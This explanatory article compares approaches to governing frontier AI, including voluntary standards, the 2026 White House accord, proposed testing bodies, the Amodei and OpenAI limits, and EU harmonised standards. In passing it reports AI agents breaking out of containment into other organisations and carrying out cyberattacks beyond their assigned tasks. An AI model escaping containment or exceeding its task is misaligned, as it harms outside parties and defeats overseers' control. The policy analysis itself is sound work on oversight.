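# Industry-led standards and binding constraints in international AI governance

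## What standards, licences and prohibitions each do

International AI governance is the body of rules, institutions and agreements through which states and companies try to control the risks of artificial intelligence across borders. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some participants favour common standards, tests and reports, with industry experts doing much of the work. Others want licences or prohibitions that can stop a company from training or releasing a system. The dispute is often described as "industry-led" against "binding", but a scheme can be both, because the first term describes who develops the rules and the second describes whether companies must follow them.

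### The instruments

A standard is a written specification of how to make, test, manage or describe something. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract requires it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) mentions two that people rely on every day, building codes and TCP/IP (the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet). Governments commonly write building codes into law, so a builder who ignores them can get into legal trouble. Ignoring TCP/IP breaks no law, but a machine that doesn't follow it cannot connect to the internet. In AI, companies are using the Model Context Protocol to standardise how models connect to outside tools.

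An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and someone else decides whether the result should restrict the model's use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security. Developers take part by agreement, and OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to California's governor that it was among the first to commit.

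A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority or the public about its tests, practices or incidents, but does not give the authority power to forbid anything. Under food labelling rules, for example, a manufacturer may sell a very sugary cereal as long as the packet lists the sugar. Several American states now have laws that require AI companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Anthropic supported those laws but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

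A licence, or approval, is permission that an authority must give before an activity may start or a product may be sold, as with a driving licence. For AI, the clearest examples are still proposals. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a federal agency, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

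A prohibition forbids an activity outright, with no test to pass for permission. Many countries ban asbestos in new buildings, however carefully the builder promises to handle it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI vastly more capable than any human, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A prohibition is a constraint, as is a licence requirement, which bars a developer from proceeding until it meets a condition.

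A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Many countries accept a visitor's driving licence because of treaties on road traffic. A treaty can contain a common standard, a reporting duty or a ban, but its obligations fall on states, which usually have to pass their own laws before companies have to change what they do. Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's appeal to the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

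### Who writes the rule, whether it binds, and whether failure stops anything

"Industry-led versus binding" runs together three questions. Who writes the rule? Is it legally obligatory? And if a developer fails it, does anything stop?

A company can choose to delay training without being required to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The decision kept the training run from starting in November, though no authority ordered it and no law prevents Anthropic from reversing it.

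Legislatures wrote the state laws on safety practices, and companies must obey them. But a company complies by publishing its practices, and it can then continue its work whatever readers think of them.

Some rules are not binding and prohibit nothing. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the voluntary commitments that the leading AI companies made in 2023, which the White House coordinated. The companies promised red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its faults, but they did not specify what results would lead them to hold a model back.

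A government can also prohibit people from using a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for all users. The company said that the government's concern, a potential security issue, did not warrant the ban.

An industry-led rule can be binding. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the AI companies would largely pay for and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of release in the American market.

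| Rule | Who writes it | Legally obligatory? | Does failure stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | The company | No | Yes, training waits until the company is satisfied |
| Red-teaming commitment of 2023 | Companies, with White House coordination | No | No |
| State laws on safety practices | Legislatures | Yes | No, the duty is only to publish |
| Hassabis's standards body in its later form (proposed) | A body with industry money and federal oversight | Yes | Yes, no release in the US |
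| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government | Yes | Yes, access ends |

A rule is legally binding if the law obliges a company or state to follow it, whether or not anybody enforces it well. The White House accord on superintelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is not binding in this sense. Trump described it as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A rule's status can also change. In its letter, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, which would have given a voluntary arrangement legal effect.

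Who imposes a stop matters as well as whether one happens, because a company that stops itself loses ground to rivals that continue and also decides when to start again. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It complained of having to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor, writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". A legal obligation can make rivals stop too. Amodei (2026) allows for both voluntary and compulsory restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)"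 to hold it back.

### The stages at which a stop can apply

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it internally, releases it to customers, or continues to sell access to it. Anthropic's delay applies to training. For internal use, Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Hassabis's review would take place before release and last up to 30 days. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to models already on sale, much like a product recall.

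Medicines and cars do most of their harm after they are sold, so a check before sale catches most of it. Such a check catches less of the harm from AI, because things can go wrong while a model is still on its developer's own computers. Miotti recounts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of containment and into another company. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, the numbers from training that make up the model, before any customer has seen it. Anthropic said that one purpose of its delay was to protect its weights better.

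Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. A company could go through several generations of models this way without releasing any of them, so a licence for release would never apply. There is some evidence of a move in that direction. The nonprofit METR, which Anthropic let examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and help from AI is a good deal less than AI working alone, but this work happens before release. Amodei's proposals would therefore let regulators block a training run or an internal use as well as a release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para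 frenar la IA de frontera*.

A regulator that acts before training has no model to evaluate, so it has to rely on the plans for the training run and on what earlier models could do. Stopping a model later disrupts people who already depend on it. After the June directive, Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that countries cut off from advanced models could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". A late stop may also fail altogether, because if a developer has published a model's weights, no order to the developer will recover the copies people have downloaded.

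### Frontier models and training compute

Any of these rules must specify which models it covers. "Frontier" is a relative term, and drafters have defined it in different ways. The 2023 commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. Read literally, that wording covers the first company to reach a new level of capability but not the second, because its equally powerful model no longer exceeds what is on the market. Hassabis would instead have the standards body choose a set of benchmarks (fixed tests with scores) and update them regularly. A model that met them would count as frontier-class, while other models from start-ups and universities would stay exempt, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

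Benchmarks require a finished model, or at least a partly trained one. Training compute is available sooner. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For the language models in common use, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer knows this figure roughly before the run starts, because it has to reserve the chips. That makes compute a natural basis for a training rule's threshold, the measured value at which a duty or limit begins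 to apply. It is harder to judge from compute how dangerous the finished model will be.

### From Evian to the call for a ban

The dispute took its present form on 17 June 2026, when G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies over a working lunch at their summit in Évian-les-Bains. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), it was only the second time G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with private-sector representatives. The press was not in the room, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed the main remarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and asked for an international forum to establish globally accepted standards for testing. Hassabis called for a standards body under American leadership that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the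 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" and wanted their cooperation on models and chips to exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that common standards would give other countries a pathway to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). That access mattered because Anthropic had taken two such models offline five days earlier. China responded by calling for a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

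Others, in growing numbers, want superintelligence banned by treaty. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the country to champion an international ban, and Sanders's bill followed within weeks. By the end of November, OpenAI and Amodei were asking for limits that developers could not pass without adequate safeguards. But Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and critics such as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answer that companies should pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

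Supporters of standards argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, so technical experts should write the tests and revise them often. Hassabis's plan calls for revisions every quarter at first. A common set of tests would also spare companies contradictory national rules and give other countries a more secure claim to the best models. Participation can begin voluntarily and become compulsory once the tests have proved sound. By contrast, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would mean giving up enormous benefits and would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

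Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in Persuasion for a ban on superintelligent systems, because they would pursue their own objectives with no human control and no technical solution is in sight. Testing before release would therefore fall far short. The ban has to be international, in Miotti's view, because one developer's restraint protects nobody if another company or country rushes ahead. States could enforce it now, because satellites can identify the data centres and very few firms can make the most advanced chips, but better algorithms and smaller hardware may make it unenforceable within a few years.

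## Checking whether a proposal can stop anything

People who draft AI rules use words such as "limit", "oversight" and "commitment" for very different arrangements, and a text full of them may leave every developer free to carry on. Five questions help a reader to find out whether it does:

1. What measured event sets the rule off?
2. Who measures, and who decides?
3. What must then stop?
4. What happens to a developer that carries on?
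5. Can a company or state leave or rewrite the rule alone?

Drink-driving laws answer all of these questions. In most American states the limit is 0.08% blood alcohol. A police officer takes the measurement, and a court decides whether the driver broke the law. A driver over the limit has to stop driving, and anyone who carries on can lose their licence or go to jail. Drivers can't raise the limit for themselves. The label "please drink responsibly" on a whisky bottle answers none of these questions, though it may do some good.

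Each question addresses a different way a proposal can fail. If a rule has no fixed measurement, a company and a regulator can argue about whether it applies until the model is on sale. An independent examiner may find something alarming, but if the company's own executives decide how to respond, nothing has to change. A ban on sales leaves the company free to use the model internally. A developer that faces no penalty only has to weigh bad publicity against profit. If a developer can change the rule on its own, it will be most tempted to do so when the rule starts to cost it money.

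A proposal's verbs also affect whether it can bind anyone. "We believe" introduces an opinion, and "should" signals advice. "Will" signals a promise, but a court can enforce it only if a contract or a law makes it binding. Legislators who want to impose a duty normally write "must" or "shall". In 2015 American negotiators insisted on changing one "shall" in the draft Paris climate agreement to "should", because "shall" would have made a recommendation about emission targets legally binding.

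### The White House accord, clause by clause

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the signers' opening statement: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In this statement of opinion, the signers make each company responsible for its own models but don't promise to do anything.

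The companies then agree to four layers of controls and audits. The clause on internal monitoring comes closest to naming a measured event. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A breakout like that of OpenAI's agents in the summer would plainly violate this clause. But the company does its own monitoring, and the clause does not require it to stop training or withdraw the model afterwards.

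Each company also sets up an internal team to check that the controls work, and hires an independent auditor to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This auditor would examine the company's procedures more than the danger of its model. If the monitoring correctly reveals that a new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, it has worked as intended. The auditor can then give a clean report, and the company can still decide to sell the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers did not choose a common auditor or testing method.

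The last layer is an independent committee of each company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company remedies any "issues". The signers defined neither an issue nor a remedy, so a committee could use this power to hold a model back or could accept a small software fix.

News reports differ in how strongly they word these clauses. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says firms "must establish" the four layers, while Business Standard writes that companies "are expected to" monitor their models, which is closer to "should". The clauses themselves use bare verbs, such as "implement", "empower" and "designate". A sentence near the end, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", turns them into a promise, though it follows another "we believe". The companies also plan to meet and "establish standards and best practices",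 but do not commit to adopting any particular one.

The signers add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law would make the steps binding and address the most common objection to the accord. But if Congress only copied the four layers into law, companies would be legally required to monitor and audit, and still no result would require them to stop.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump himself called the arrangement "self-policing". Amodei, who signed the accord, has welcomed it but argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that at the signing,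 the vice president defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. These are reasons to want the controls, or to oppose anything stricter, but they don't explain what would happen if a company dropped the controls.

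On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

### Hassabis's testing body

Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it, and an expelled firm can't deal with the public because federal law requires firms that do so to be members.

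Hassabis's proposed body would start without the power to stop anything. In a voluntary phase, it would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow". Until then, a company could avoid the tests by not submitting its model, and "could quickly follow" sets no date for that to change.

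In its compulsory form, the body would answer most of the five questions. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, the body's benchmarks would determine which models it covers, and it would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. Since the body would write the tests, it would presumably also set the pass mark. A developer that failed or refused to take part would lose access to the US market.

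The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. That is a much larger power than refusing one release. A drafter would have to settle who could call a slowdown, what evidence they would need, and whether a company could ignore it. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

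One worry about such a body is that the companies it polices would pay for it and help write its rules. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised the idea. Their support would make the body easier to set up, but it could also mean they expect the rules to be mild. Hassabis's plan includes some protection against company influence. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use, according to Fortune (2026), and the government would oversee the body. How well this works depends on who appoints the experts and whether they can outvote the companies.

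American law could reach a foreign company that wants to sell in the United States, but not a Chinese developer that sells only at home. Hassabis presents the body as a beginning, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) quotes him as writing that the United States is well placed "to take the first step". The safeguards he wants for "recursively self-improving systems" pose a harder problem, because a review shortly before release would come too late for them. Only the slowdown power could apply to work that a company keeps to itself.

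Hassabis published his plan in July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former federal AI officials. The SEC would oversee the body in that proposal too. According to Fortune, the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. Hassabis hoped the body he proposed would be working before the end of 2026. The accord that Trump signed in September instead leaves each company to work with its own auditor.

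### Amodei's move from aircraft to control rods

Amodei asked for progressively stronger rules during 2026. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic had thought it was too early for laws that went beyond transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law could easily have missed the real ones. In June 2026 it proposed compulsory tests, like those for new aircraft, for models above a threshold of training compute. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would examine four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could then "block or deter deployment".

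The June proposal specifies an event, an examiner, an authority and what would be stopped, which is deployment but not training or internal use. Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

According to The Indian Express, he had hardened his position by September because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside examiners with an employee's access), speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

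Two of these principles could stop work before release. InfoCom reports that under "pacing the frontier", the authorities could block a model's training as well as its deployment if its capabilities passed certain thresholds while its safeguards lagged behind. The speed limit is Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

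Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and Anthropic's own experimental 14-day wait to 26. The rule would therefore slow a company that could build a successor in a week more than one that needs several months for each model. It also wouldn't limit how much more capable each new model may be. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The figures above support Yoon's objection as it applies to the wait. The power to block training could do much more, but its effect depends on thresholds that Amodei has left open in what he calls "an early outline".

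Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that even well-chosen thresholds would help. They argue that regulators cannot safely approve models case by case because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose in future. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The two sides disagree about whether tests can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and if tests can't, giving them legal force does not help much.

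A related complaint is that companies can satisfy such rules in their documents without following them in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but expects companies to game them, and accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. Amodei's embedded evaluators could partly address this by comparing what a company reports with what it does. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule.

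Other critics think the plan gives the state too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei does not say how to restrain the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that rules which only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". The June proposal already included some safeguards against these problems. It confined the power to block a model to the four dangers, called for protection against political favouritism, and set a compute threshold that would exempt smaller developers. The rules could still favour incumbents, because a newcomer that grows past the threshold would face the full cost of compliance with much less money to meet it.

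Waiting could also let Chinese developers catch up. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's report on Amodei's essay. If each wait lasted the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers never waited, the lead would disappear after two to six generations. This estimate is pessimistic, because a company can do other work while it waits. Amodei proposes slowing China down by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. Concern about losing the lead is also one of his reasons for rejecting the pause that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to put into law.

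### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published its own call for limits on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. Its central idea is to limit "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This goes further than Amodei's pacing principle, which lets a company continue as long as its safeguards keep up. OpenAI also proposes that companies pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

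OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. At the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. But OpenAI gives no value for that threshold or any later one, and it sets no ceiling. It does not name an authority to judge the safeguards, and it describes how far AI should exceed human intelligence as a question that "society must answer". It is unclear whether "progress" beyond a threshold means training a model, using it or selling it. A company that passed a threshold without the required safeguards would face no penalty.

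The limits are to be "evolving" and can change as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. This is reasonable, since a fixed limit could remain in place after the danger that justified it has passed. But if nobody is responsible for changing the limit, each company can decide for itself that its techniques have improved enough. OpenAI's firmest statement is that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. This is a preference, and OpenAI adds in the next sentence that every frontier laboratory "should be willing" to make the same commitment.

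OpenAI responds to the charge of vagueness by calling its two ideas principles for shaping standards, which companies and governments would still have to write, and says that interpreting them will always take some judgement. It has also published its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive, so that others can start to compare. These results are a concrete contribution to the first question, about measurement, but the other four questions remain open.

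### The answers side by side

The table takes the Hassabis and Amodei proposals in the form they would have if Congress enacted them.

| | White House accord | Hassabis's testing body | Amodei's November principles | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What measured event sets the rule off? | None; companies look for "issues" | A frontier-class model fails the body's tests | Capabilities pass a threshold and safeguards lag; a more capable model starts the wait | A model reaches a capability threshold, with no value given |
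| Who measures, and who decides? | The company and its auditor measure; its board committee decides | The body, with federal agencies and oversight | Public agencies or licensed testers measure; the government decides | Nobody named |
| What must then stop? | Nothing specified | Release in the US | Training or deployment; during the wait, use in building successors | "Progress" past the threshold |
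| What happens to a developer that carries on? | No legal penalty | It loses the American market | It breaks the law; penalties still to be written | No penalty |
| Can a company or state leave or rewrite the rule alone? | Yes, any company can | A company cannot; the US can | A company cannot; the US can | No rule on leaving or changing |

None of the four schemes would bind more than one country. A future Congress could repeal either of the two enacted schemes without another country's consent, and no other government could hold the United States to them.

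Congress has made little progress on AI legislation under Republican control, but Democrats take over both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

A bill can also use the language of these proposals and do something else. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. A regulator would struggle to prove in advance that such harm was imminent, so the power might almost never apply. Amodei says that getting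 as much of his five principles as possible into law will be one of his "top priorities". Bullock doubts this and suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

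## Judging what voluntary standards and self-policing achieve

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, so American AI companies mostly work under standards and safety policies that they wrote or helped to write. The European Union has given some standards legal force. Older industries have also tried to police themselves, and there are figures on the results for two of them, chemicals and nuclear power.

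### How experts write a technical standard

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. It writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and neither organization is a government agency.

ISO makes a standard in six stages. A member proposes it, and the countries that take part in the relevant committee vote on whether to begin. If a majority agree and at least five nominate experts, a working group writes drafts until its members reach consensus. These experts act as individuals rather than as national delegates, though an employer usually pays for their time. The committee then revises the text, and all of ISO's members have three months to comment and vote on it. ISO publishes the standard after a final yes-or-no vote, which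 takes two more months.

In both of the later votes, a draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote. The draft needs at least 20 votes from the 30, and it fails if 11 or more of the 40 countries oppose it. A fairly small minority can therefore block a standard, which encourages drafters to seek wording that nearly everyone can accept. When companies and countries disagree about how much risk is too much, they often find it easier to agree on a procedure and leave out a numerical limit.

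The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The standards cover topics such as terminology, data quality and the robustness of neural networks.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard that companies most often advertise. It is a management system standard, like the older ISO 9001 for quality. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, makes particular people responsible for it, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It chooses controls from a list in an annex and has to justify leaving any out. It then audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An outside firm can check all this and issue a certificate.

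ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for managing AI risk, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard is like a hygiene rule that requires a restaurant to decide how cold its fridge should be, write the number down and keep a log. Such a rule is useful, but it doesn't require the fridge to stay below 5°C. Similarly, a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, not that its models are safe.

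Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported. The standard sets no minimum level of containment for test environments, so the certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake.

A process standard is still useful. Nobody yet knows the right numerical limit for many AI risks, and a wrong one could do more harm than none. Keeping a log can also help a company notice that its fridge has broken. But a drafter who wants a rule that stops dangerous models has to add the limit separately.

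### How European law makes a voluntary standard matter

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes its method from European product safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Legislators write the essential requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies fill in the technical detail. For example, the Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves engineers to work out what good oversight involves.

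The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once they have written it, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that the company is breaking the law.

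Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants. One follows the harmonised standard and can answer a regulator's first questions by showing that it does. The other designs its own method of oversight, which is also legal, but it has to persuade the regulator that the method satisfies the Act. Most companies will probably choose the standard because it is cheaper and safer, so it ends up shaping most of the market even though it is voluntary.

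The people who write the standards have a good deal of power. In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as private bodies and said it was not responsible for the content they produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that a 2016 court ruling makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the process. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the AI committee, but they do not draft the standards, and the Commission cannot change technical content that meets the legal requirements.

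Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. That makes the complaint about large companies hard to prove or refute. Trade unions describe cost as another obstacle. According to slides from a January meeting held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), "only 'professional' standardizers can afford to participate", and the unions don't have 34 experts to send, one for each voting national body. Unions have a formal right to give an opinion, which the same slides describe as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

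The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that the public's lack of access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership raised significant issues, because harmonised standards are part of EU law (letter in European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In late November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

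### Where the European standards stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it was approved at public enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. In the meantime, companies could receive the presumption of conformity for following a text with known objections.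 The boards also postponed new projects that weren't part of the Commission's request, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC (2025)).

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). This was almost three and a half years after the original request. Companies that follow the standard will get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption doesn't extend to the other articles.

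According to the Commission, ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose because its aims and definitions differ from the Act's. A company can use the standard to manage risks to itself as well as to other people, while the Act is about protecting the public.

The other standards are still in development. The draft on risk management, which may matter most for safety, went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The German comment period did not end until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so CEN and CENELEC will struggle to finish the standard this year. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify them either.

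These delays have postponed the law itself. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and moved the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The amendment cites the missing standards as one reason. A legislature that relies on a private committee for the detail of its law should decide in advance what happens if the committee is late. Otherwise, companies may benefit from working slowly on the standards, whether or not anyone intends it.

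### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

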